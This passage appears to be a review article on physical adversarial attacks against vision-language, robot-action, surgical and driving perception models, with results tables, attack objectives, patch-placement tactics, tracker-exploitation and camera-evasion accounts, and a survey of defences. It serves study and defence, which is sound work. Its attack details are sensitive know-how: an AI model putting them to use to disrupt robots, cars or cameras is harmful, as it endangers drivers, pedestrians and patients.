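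Guo and colleagues made patches for 992 street photos and asked twelve general-purpose models which object was most likely to affect the vehicle's next decision. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the attack's false target, a stop sign. The success rate was highest on GPT-4o, at 40.3%, and lowest on Qwen2.5-VL-max, at 10.9%. Without a patch, it was zero on every model. Two earlier patch methods designed for classifiers and detectors reached at most 8.8% on any model. Extended reasoning lowered the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly, from 14.5% to 12.3%.

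Despite the method's name, there is little evidence that it works in the physical world. Unlike most patches, these could change each pixel by only 16 levels, less than the average error from printing and scanning in Sharif and colleagues' test. The patches survived JPEG compression fairly well, with success on GPT-4o falling only to 33.9%, but compression does not reproduce a printer's colour errors. The team reports ten real-world scenes and shows an example that worked, but gives no success rate. The test also measured what the models described, not how a vehicle would have driven.

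### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, divide OpenVLA, a widely used example, into four parts:

action = H(L(P(V(image)), instruction))

1. The vision encoder V turns the image into vectors that describe its regions.
2. The projector P converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
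3. The language model L combines them with the instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate".
4. The action head H turns the result into a command of seven numbers that move the arm and gripper.

The camera records a new image after the robot carries out each command, so a patch on the table can interfere many times during one task. A large enough disturbance of the vectors can spoil the movement, so the attacker does not have to choose a wrong action for the robot.

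Lu and colleagues' attack, UPA-RFAS, optimises a patch covering about 5% of the image to push the vectors after the projector far from their normal values. Two further terms in the objective draw the language model's attention to the patch and make the patch's vectors resemble those of common command words such as "open" or "left". The attack also adds faint noise to each training image to counteract the patch, so the patch must cause changes that are hard to undo.

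### How far a shift carries over

The attacker can measure the shift only on a substitute. Lu and colleagues derived a bound on how much of it must reach the target, on the assumption that the two models' features are linked by a matrix A plus an error e:

target features(x) = substitute features(x) · A + e(x)

Let Δz be the shift that the patch causes in the substitute's features and Δg the shift in the target's. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives Δg = Δz · A + Δe. The matrix shrinks a vector at most to σ_min(A) times its length, where σ_min is the matrix's smallest singular value. If the error changes by at most ε, it can cancel no more than ε of what remains:

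‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Suppose the patch shifts the substitute's features by 10 units, σ_min is 0.5 and ε is 2. The target's features must then shift by at least 3 units. If σ_min is 0.1 instead, the bound is −1, so the target's features might not shift at all.

As evidence for the assumption, Lu and colleagues report that a single linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, and that the two models' features were almost perfectly correlated in some directions. Neither finding supplies the values the bound needs. The bound depends on the smallest singular value, which describes the direction that carries over worst, and the near-perfect correlations describe only the directions that carry over best. The bound also needs an ε that covers patched images, which may fit the linear map less well than ordinary ones. Even a guaranteed shift in the features might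 not make the task fail, so the bound explains why transfer is possible but does not predict how often it will happen.

Results varied in the simulated tests. Lu and colleagues built one patch using a version of OpenVLA trained on simulated scenes and another using a version trained on footage of real robots. They tested both patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of household tasks, running each target 400 times per patch. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

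| Target | No patch | Patch from simulated scenes | Patch from real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patches disabled OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, in many tasks but had little effect on π0, which has a different design and different training data. The paper labels the last column "physical", but only the substitute's training footage was physical, and the robots in the test were simulated.

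### A patch beneath the object

A year later, *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026) reported much stronger transfer between designs, including to π0. The main change was to put the patch under the object the robot had to handle. The patch represents a 25-centimetre square, and the program renders it for both of the robot's cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist. Objects in front of the patch hide part of it, as they would in reality.

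The team built the patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a robot model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. For a clean and a patched view of the same moment, the program compares the internal values H from which the model is about to read off its actions, and maximises:

distance = 1 − cos(H_patched, H_clean)

A second version measured the size of the difference as well as its direction and gave similar results. Because neither version targets a particular wrong movement, one patch could be optimised over ten different tasks at once.

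The team then tested the same patch on FastWAM and four other policies in LIBERO, with 400 runs per policy and condition. As a control, they put a patch of random pixels in the same places. The table gives the average share of tasks completed with the version that uses the formula above. The last column is the difference between the random and optimised patches.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Extra loss from optimising |
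|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, the substitute | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% | 29.75 points |
| LaWAM, a world action model | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 55.5 points |
| Cosmos Policy, a world action model | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% | 47.25 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 37.5 points |
| π0, a VLA model | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% | 50.25 points |

### What the random patch shows

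The optimised patch lowered FastWAM's success rate by 63 percentage points, but a patch of random pixels lowered it by about 33, so more than half of the drop needed no optimisation. On tasks that test spatial relations, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of runs with the random patch and 49% with the optimised one, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 runs each. On tasks that test different objects, the difference was clear, with 69% success under the random patch and 8% under the optimised one.

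Random pixels did much less harm to the other four policies, accounting for between a tenth and a quarter of the total loss. The results on these policies are therefore better evidence for the attack than the result on FastWAM, even though the attacker had full access only to FastWAM. Comparing success only with and without the optimised patch would have hidden this difference.

The control does not explain why FastWAM is so sensitive. It may respond badly to any unfamiliar surface under an object, or random pixels may be especially disruptive. A plain square or an ordinary placemat would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the team tested neither.

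When the team moved the optimised patch to three fixed places on the table, FastWAM completed 73% to 86% of tasks, more than with random pixels under the object. For FastWAM, the patch's position therefore mattered more than its content. LaWAM showed the opposite in most positions, completing 81% to 91% of tasks with the optimised patch elsewhere on the table and 92% with random pixels under the object.

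Patch position may also help explain the conflicting results for π0. In this study, an adapted version of UPA-RFAS placed under the objects reduced π0's success rate to 49%, whereas Lu and colleagues, who kept the patch clear of the objects, measured 84% to 86%. The substitute model also differed, so position may not be the whole explanation.

The attacker can also choose which part of a task fails by where they place the patch. Six of the tasks involve moving two objects in turn. With the patch under the second object, the five policies together completed only 7 of 300 runs. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. This suggests that the patch mainly disrupts work on the object above it. The team did not repeat this test with random pixels, so it is unclear how much the optimised pattern contributed.

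### Tests on real robots

Evidence from printed patches on real robots is much weaker than evidence from simulation. Lu and colleagues tried their patch on three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. They report no trials with a random patch. The main text of *One Patch, Many Policies* gives no success rates for its printed patches.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of trials on real equipment, 620 runs with a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. None of them involved printed patches. The team trained three kinds of policy, including π0, on 80 to 100 human demonstrations per task. Nobody yet uses such policies on patients, and the robot worked on soft models of tissue. In one task it removed a piece of foam that stood for dead tissue, and in the other it pushed a needle through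 a model wound.

In telesurgery, camera images may travel over a public network. The team assumed that an attacker could alter them on the way and had full access to the policy, which makes this a digital attack on a physical robot. They compared three methods: adding the same faint perturbation to every frame, computing a new one for each frame, and using a trained network to make changes that resemble shifts in lighting. The table gives the share of tasks completed when the attacks aimed only to disrupt the robot, with 30 trials per cell across the three policies.

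| Change to the video | Removing tissue | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 60% |
| Random noise | 77% | 57% |
| Fixed perturbation | 37% | 20% |
| New perturbation for each frame | 0% | 0% |
| Imitated lighting changes | 0% | 0% |

Jin and colleagues report that the attacks, including those that tried to push the robot in a chosen direction, reduced the success rate by an average of 61%. Their tables show that this is a drop in percentage points, from about 72% to 11%, so the attacks prevented roughly five in six successes.

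Random noise had almost no effect in the surgical experiment, so the damage came from the design of the perturbations. This is consistent with the large effect of random pixels on FastWAM, because the surgical control added faint noise to the whole image, while the FastWAM control put a conspicuous new object exactly where the robot had to work.

Pushing the robot in a chosen direction was harder than making it fail. The targeted joint's movement changed by at most 4.6% on average, and the method that computed a new perturbation for each frame sometimes pushed it slightly the wrong way. That method also took three to five seconds per frame on the two larger policies, which visibly slowed the video. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of attacked trials and took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds on average to notice a problem, depending on the method.

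*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives the attacker continuous control of a robot. It targets diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into a series of actions that suits the camera image. The team prepared a patch for each of four directions, and a human operator steered the robot by switching between them in the video stream. Operators reached their own targets in all 40 trials of each of four tasks, three in simulation and one with a real wheeled robot. This attack also required full access to the policy and digital control of the video, and Yin and colleagues left physical patches to future work.

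### Learning from demonstrations

Most of the robot policies in these studies learned by copying recorded human demonstrations and received no reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about the 2016 prediction, which concerned reinforcement learning agents. In both kinds of policy, one error can lead to another. But demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, so a robot trained on them may have little experience of recovering from mistakes. A reinforcement learning agent makes many mistakes during training and may learn to correct them, although the attacks on game-playing agents show that this does not guarantee robustness.

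Lu and colleagues mention vision-language-action (VLA) models that are trained with reinforcement learning after imitation learning. Testing the same patch on such a model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training makes a robot harder to disrupt.

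## From a wrong prediction to a failed system

A driving system usually has several steps between the camera and the brakes, and later steps can compensate for mistakes in earlier ones. Most of the stop-sign and clothing experiments counted the frames in which a detector missed an object, but did not test whether a car would then fail to stop for it.

### From detection to braking

A tracker links the detector's results from one frame to the next, estimates each object's speed and predicts where it will be. It typically starts following an object only after the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and drops it only after R missed frames in a row (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *ControlLoc*). The open-source driving system Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and Autoware uses H = 3 and R = 5. With either setting, the "sports ball" that a detector reported for two frames in the 2017 road test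 would not have become a tracked object.

The system may also check the camera's results against LiDAR or a map that already contains the stop sign. A planner then decides how to respond to the tracked objects, and a controller works the brakes. A missed detection does no harm if the system finds the object again while there is still room to stop. At speed v and deceleration a, the car needs:

braking distance = v² / (2a)

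A car travelling at 35 miles per hour (15.6 metres per second) needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and about 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. An attack that hides a stop sign only when the car is more than 40 metres away still leaves enough room to stop in either case. An attack that hides the sign until the car is 15 metres away makes the car cross the stop line, even if the detector finds the sign in every later frame.

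### Ten missed frames in a row

Suppose a tracker drops an object after ten missed frames in a row, and an attack makes the detector miss each frame independently with probability p. The detector misses all of a given ten frames with probability p¹⁰. An approaching car records many overlapping runs of ten frames, so the attacker's wait for the first run of ten misses also matters. That wait averages (1 − p¹⁰) / ((1 − p) · p¹⁰) frames.

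| Chance of missing each frame | Chance of missing a given ten | Average wait | Time at 20 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,046 frames | 102 seconds |
| 80% | 11% | 42 frames | 2.1 seconds |
| 98% | 82% | 11 frames | 0.6 seconds |

An attack that works on half of frames would almost never break the track before the car reached the sign. With an attack that works on 80% of frames, a car going 35 miles per hour would travel about 33 metres before the track broke, which may or may not be soon enough.

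A detector that misses the object in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same picture. If the detector always missed the object in either all ten frames or none, the chance of missing all ten at p = 80% would be 80% instead of 11%. This clustering makes it easier to break a track than it would be if frames were independent. But successful detections cluster too, often at close range, where the object is large in the image. If they begin before the car has to brake, the tracker picks the object up again and the attack fails.

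### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether existing attacks would make a simulated car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs carrying three published attacks, including the earlier sticker attack on YOLO v2, and filmed each sign from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They then measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands. In the simulator, they randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a braking controller.

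In ten runs per test with the default settings, no attack made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. Yet the attacks' average success rate was 45% when judged by the detector's output alone.

Even that 45% overstates their effect, because the detectors also missed clean signs at long range. Averaged over the nine bands, the attack on YOLO v2 succeeded 71.2% of the time, but YOLO v2 also missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, since it never found one beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

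The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the sign, including an improved attack that Wang and colleagues designed.

| Distance | Clean sign | Existing attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15 to 20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20 to 25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25 to 30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30 to 35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35 to 40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |

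The existing attack worked almost perfectly beyond 30 metres. At 35 miles per hour, the car could still stop if it began braking about 20 metres from the line, and by then the detector had been finding the sign regularly for several metres.

The result depends on the car's settings. When the team varied the tracker's limits and the braking strength at 35 miles per hour, the existing attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. All the violations occurred with gentle braking, in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The paper gives no results for a clean sign under these settings, and with a braking distance of 36 metres, YOLOv5 might sometimes have detected even a clean sign too late.

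Deleting detections at random also treats the frames within each distance band as independent. At 35 miles per hour, the car records about six frames between 30 and 25 metres, and Apollo's tracker drops an object after six misses in a row. With a miss rate of 51.6%, the chance of missing all six is about 2% if the frames are independent, but 52% if the detector always misses either all of them or none. The simulation may therefore have underestimated how often the existing attacks would make the tracker drop an object.

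### Aiming at the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to how earlier attacks used EOT. Those attacks sampled the sign's size in the image evenly, but an approaching camera does not record all sizes equally often. For a sign of width L at distance D, seen through a lens of focal length f, the size in the image is:

s = L · f / D

If the sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres, it grows to 60 pixels over the next 20 metres of driving and to 120 pixels over the 10 metres after that. The second stretch has half as many frames, spread over twice as many sizes, so each size gets a quarter as many. In general, the number of frames at a given size s is proportional to 1/s².

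The improved attack samples sizes in these proportions. It also excludes distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector rarely finds a clean sign. This focuses the optimisation on the frames that determine whether the car brakes in time.

The team tested three attacks with and without these changes. They excluded three combinations of attack and speed in which the car sometimes ran even a clean sign. In the remaining six, the changes raised the average violation rate from zero to about 72%. Correcting the sizes alone raised it to 20%, and restricting the distances alone raised it to 28%. The average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose only from 55% to 73%, so most of the increase in violations came from where the misses occurred.

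The attack's success also depended on the car's speed. On YOLOv5, the improved attack caused violations in 100% of runs at 35 miles per hour and 80% at 30, but only 10% at 25, even with a smoothness penalty added to help it. At 25, the car can stop in about 10 metres, so the attack has to keep the sign hidden at much closer range.

Existing attacks did better at hiding pedestrians. When Wang and colleagues digitally added the pattern from Xu and colleagues' T-shirt to footage of a person, the simulated car hit the person in 47% of runs on average. An improved version of the pattern raised that to 82%. The original pattern's rate ranged from zero on two detectors at 25 miles per hour to 100% on YOLOv2 at 30 and 35. They report no comparison with an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions may reflect the detectors' normal weaknesses. But the results contradict the paper's broad conclusion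 that existing attacks have no effect on the whole system.

All of these attacks required full knowledge of the detector, and the team did not test them on a real self-driving car.

### Moving a tracked vehicle

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory instead of outlasting it. *ControlLoc* makes the detector report a vehicle slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches the shifted box to the same vehicle and estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways. The attack then hides the vehicle for a few frames, while the tracker continues to predict the false movement.

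The error can outlast the attack because the tracker keeps following the false path for up to R frames, and it must detect the real vehicle H times in a row before giving it a new track. With R = 40, one of the settings in the stop-sign study, a false track could last two seconds at 20 frames per second. A car going 35 miles per hour travels 31 metres in that time.

Ma and colleagues aimed to make a vehicle ahead seem to leave the lane, which could cause a collision, or a parked vehicle seem to enter it, which could cause an emergency stop. On recorded driving clips, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of trials across four detectors and four trackers, and needed an average of 2.8 frames. A trial counted as a success if the tracker could no longer match the real vehicle to any existing track.

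The physical test used a screen mounted on the back of a car and a camera driven towards it. The attack needs a screen because it uses one pattern to shift the bounding box and another to hide the vehicle, and a single print cannot show both. Apollo's detector and tracker then processed 360 video clips. The attack succeeded in 79% of them (87% under cloud, 77% in sun and 73% at night), while an earlier attack of this kind never succeeded.

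The team transferred the measured displacements to a simulator running Apollo. The abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, but the detailed results give 72.1% and 82.9%. Neither occurred without the attack. Collisions were less common at low speeds, because the false track could expire before the car reached the obstacle.

The attack worked in 76.8% of runs when Apollo relied mainly on its camera, even though the system combined several sensors. When Apollo relied mainly on LiDAR, the LiDAR often corrected the error. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector and some knowledge of the tracker's settings.

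### Existing attacks on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether sign-hiding attacks transfer to four recent cars from best-selling US brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both. The team combined each of three published attacks with each of two substitute models and tried every combination on all five sign-recognition functions, for 30 tests.

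The attack hid the sign in two of the 30 tests, and in both it did so in all three runs. Both successes were on the stop-sign function of the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

A success means that the sign was missing from the car's display when the driver needed it. The test did not measure whether a car would have driven past a stop sign by itself. The team drove at only 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park. An attack that works a third of the time can also easily fail three times in a row. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code, but on known models their versions performed about as well as the originals, or better.

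The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four of them, so the true coverage could be much smaller. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in another car during real driving, and that the attack did not require access to the system's model.

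### Signs that the car remembers

Some of the cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the sign's position. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing that position.

This makes hiding a sign harder, because a single successful detection can undo the attack. Suppose the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each period independently with probability x. Then:

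chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If x is 50% and m is 5, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time and creating a false one about 97%. As with missed frames, success in one period makes success in the next more likely. This raises the success rate for hiding and lowers it for creating, so the true gap is probably smaller.

The team used a version of these formulas to reassess printed attacks on research models. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, three hiding attacks had average success rates of 47.5% to 87.1% per frame. Allowing for memory reduced these rates to between 5.2% and 45.1%. A false-sign attack from one of the same papers was less successful per frame than that paper's hiding attack, but after allowing for memory it reached 87.6% with full knowledge and 64.2% on unfamiliar models. These rates are calculated,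 and the team did not try false-sign attacks on the four cars.

Memory alone does not explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car the attacks fooled had one. Differences between the cars' detectors and the substitute models probably mattered too.

### A patterned car and a Flock camera

Surveillance cameras may be easier to evade than a car's sign recognition, because someone avoiding detection can cover a whole vehicle with a pattern. In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose network reads number plates across the US. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an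 AI-generated pattern* (2026). Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

A fuller account in September, from Carscoops (2026), was less favourable. The software was more than 90% confident that the plain Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said that the camera saves a photo only if its confidence is at least 75%. The software still detected the car when the pattern covered only the body, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

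The demonstration suggests that the finished wrap could evade this camera, but does not show how reliably. Carscoops does not report the number of passes or any results for different distances, speeds or lighting. It also does not describe a comparison with a car with an ordinary wrap and covered windows. Covering the windows hides a feature that helps a detector recognise a car, so the pattern may have contributed only part of the effect.

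Swearingen says his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tested. But he told Fast Company Middle East he was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once. Defeating each model separately is therefore weak evidence that a pattern would work against an unfamiliar commercial camera.

### Interference outside research

People are trying to avoid Flock's camera network with physical barriers and AI-generated patterns, according to *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026). Much of the documented interference requires no knowledge of machine learning. NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) found vandalism in at least 36 states, based on local news reports. People had stolen cameras, sawed them down, shot at them and covered them in paint or stickers.

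A count of damaged cameras does not measure how often people have used adversarial patterns maliciously. Such use would also be harder to notice than a sawn-off pole, because a car that the software misses may leave no record. These reports concern surveillance cameras and are not evidence about attacks on vehicles.

### Is the danger overstated?

The argument that the threat is overstated rests mainly on tests of production cars, in which most published attacks failed even at walking pace. Success rates against detectors can also include misses that would have happened without an attack, as they did with YOLO v2. Someone who wants to make a driver miss a stop sign can simply cover or remove it, which requires no model and works on human drivers too.

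However, these tests used attacks designed for a detector alone. The improved stop-sign attack required the same knowledge of the detector as the earlier ones, but it raised the violation rate from zero to about 72%. *ControlLoc* needs to mislead the detector for only a few frames because the tracker prolongs the error. The tests on production cars covered only hiding attacks, although the same study's formulas predict that false signs are easier to create. A tracker or a memory can therefore protect a car against one attack and strengthen another.

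An important open question is whether attacks designed for whole systems also transfer to unfamiliar detectors. The study of production cars included only attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests, which ruled out the improved stop-sign attack. Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial system either, and they acknowledge that earlier attacks had little effect on such systems. To answer the question, researchers would need to build whole-system attacks on substitute models and try them on production cars, using both false signs and hidden ones.

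## Defences for perception models

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio hoped in 2016 that others would find effective defences. Wei and colleagues group later defences against physical attacks by whether they act before, inside or after the model. Researchers have tested most of them on edited images, often with attacks designed for an undefended model, which can make a weak defence look strong.

### Training on attacked images

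In its usual form, adversarial training solves two nested problems:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters and L is its loss on image x with true label y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation δ within the limit ε can cause. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so training approximates it with an iterative attack. The 2016 version used one-step attacks, which probably explains why iterative ones defeated it.

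A model trained this way learns to ignore faint changes, typically of up to 4 or 8 brightness levels per pixel. A patch changes fewer pixels but can change each one much more, by up to about 127 levels in either direction if the pixel is mid-grey. In a linear model whose weights all have the same size, a patch covering just over 3% of a mid-grey image can therefore shift the score as much as changing every pixel by 4 levels. A larger patch can shift the score more than any change used in training.

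To cover patches, training needs a different inner problem:

max over ‖M · δ‖∞ ≤ β of L(f_θ(x + M · δ), y)

The mask M confines the change to the patch, and β is much larger than ε. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) placed each training patch at a random position on an object, because a detector could learn to locate objects from patches in a fixed position. It divided the patch into 64 squares, kept the half with the largest gradients, and added a faint perturbation to the whole image. Reusing gradients kept the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

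The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN, measured as average precision in detecting people in image files. The attacks use the patch from Thys and colleagues' hand-held board and the two clothing patterns from Hu's group. The attacker knows the defence in every case.

| Defence | No attack | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
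| NAPGuard, a patch finder | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Training on faint changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on faint changes helped even against patterns it was not designed for. A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4% against the patch but less than 2% against either clothing pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that the faint changes keep the model from overfitting to the training patches. The benefit also depends on the detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer, PBCAT reached only 16.8% against the repeating texture.

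*Manifold-Oriented Training for Adversarially Robust Aerial Object Detection under Data Scarcity* (2026) provides some evidence that a training method called ARMOR (unrelated to the drone controller of the same name) can defend against printed patches. With a physical patch in view, the trained detector's confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.01 without a defence. When motion blurred the images, the method still resisted attacks but did worse than the alternatives on clean scenes.

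### Finding and removing patches

A program can also clean the image before the model receives it, by finding suspicious areas and blacking them out, blurring them or repainting them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The table shows the average precision for detecting people with four of these defences, under attacks that were not designed to get around them.

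| Defence | How it finds patches | Average result | Worst result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 20.6% | 44 ms |
| PAD | Large segmentation model and differences in meaning | 76.1% | 41.0% | About 30 s |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% | About 12 s |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% | 71 ms |

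A car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers about 190 metres in 12 seconds, so only the faster methods could help it brake in time. Even *PatchBlock* (2026), a defence for small devices, takes 0.33 to 1.38 seconds per image on a set of pedestrian photos. The paper calls this feasible for real-time use, but the car would travel between 5 and 22 metres in that time.

These defences have trouble finding natural-looking patches. SAC changed average precision by less than 0.2 points against two attacks that produce such patches, although those patches were also weaker. Retraining defences on a wider range of patches raised average precision by about 15 points, but the gains on unfamiliar patches were uneven. On one such patch, SAC improved from 4.2% to 71.3%, while another defence, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

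Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 kinds of patch at distances of up to 9 metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of head-on. PAD, one of the best defences on image files, did worse than several others on these photographs because it often mistook people for patches.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined removal with adversarial training. Their program looks for strong contrast at several scales. For each block of four pixels, with a and b above c and d, it calculates differences such as:

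(b + d − a − c) / 2

The program measures horizontal, vertical and diagonal contrast in blocks of the image, using a similar formula for each direction. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the horizontal formula gives 0 for a uniform block and 1 for a block with a black left half and a white right half. The program repeats the calculation on coarser versions of the image and blurs every area where the combined contrast exceeds a threshold.

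An attacker who knows the threshold can evade the program by keeping the pattern within about 43 brightness levels. This lowered an ordinary Faster R-CNN's average precision to 58.8%, but an adversarially trained one still reached 92.7%, because such training helps most against low-contrast patterns. The combined defence reached 88.0% under the strongest of three attacks designed for it, 70.1% against the repeating texture, 54.6% against camouflage, and 96.1% on clean photos. Processing time rose from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

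In videos of people wearing two real adversarial outfits, the combined defence scored 100%. But the clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector, and adversarial training alone scored at least 99%. Adversarial training can also reduce performance on clean images. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained YOLOv8 scored 66.3%, while a similarly trained Faster R-CNN scored 96.0% on the same photos.

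Diffusion cleaning works on the whole image. One method, DiffPure, adds noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model trained on natural images (*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, 2026). The noise can mask a faint perturbation, and the denoising step moves the image back towards a natural one. Noise strong enough to mask a bold patch would probably also hide much of the object. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes existing versions as impractically slow and limited in robustness.

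### When the attacker knows the defence

Many defences failed because they hid the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value to a multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adversarial images still exist, but an ordinary attack that follows the gradient fails to find them.

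*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how attackers can estimate gradients that a defence hides. If the defence rounds the input, for example, the attacker runs the rounding step normally but treats it as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). Seven of nine defences from a single machine-learning conference relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

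A fair adaptive test attacks the whole system, including any cleaning step. It needs a usable gradient for every step and an extra loss term for any component that detects attacks. Testers should try several attacks and report the most damaging one. If random noise or a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative attack with the same perturbation limit, the iterative attack is not working properly. Testing a physical defence also requires a new print designed against the defended system.

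Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, while PAD and DIFFender resisted them relatively well. They attribute this resistance to complex or random components that make gradients hard to use. Earlier defences that made gradients hard to use looked stronger than they were, so PAD and DIFFender still need tests with better attacks.

The history of diffusion cleaning supports this caution. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most papers had assumed that the strongest test was an attack that does not use the defence's own gradients. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) then introduced an attack designed for the cleaning process. Compared with the best earlier attacks, it lowered accuracy by more than 20% on small images and more than 10% on ImageNet.

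### Defences tested on driving models

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on two driving tasks. In one, the model from OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead in recorded video, and the attacks altered the part of the image showing that vehicle. The table gives the average error under Auto-PGD, an iterative attack. Positive values mean that the model overestimated the distance.

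| Defence | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60 to 80 m | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | None |
| Median blur | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | None |
| Diffusion cleaning | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1 to 2 s |

Three of the defences removed most of the error at close range, where it is most dangerous. However, random changes made distant vehicles seem much too close. Adversarial training looks best in this table, but with simple random noise, the adversarially trained model underestimated distances of 60 to 80 metres by an average of 43 metres. Such an error could make a car brake hard for a vehicle that is still far away. Individual errors may be larger, since positive and negative errors cancel in these averages.

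The other task was finding stop signs with YOLOv8. Under a one-step attack, diffusion cleaning raised mean average precision from 72.7% with no defence to 97.8%, while training only on images with sticker attacks lowered it to 40.8%.

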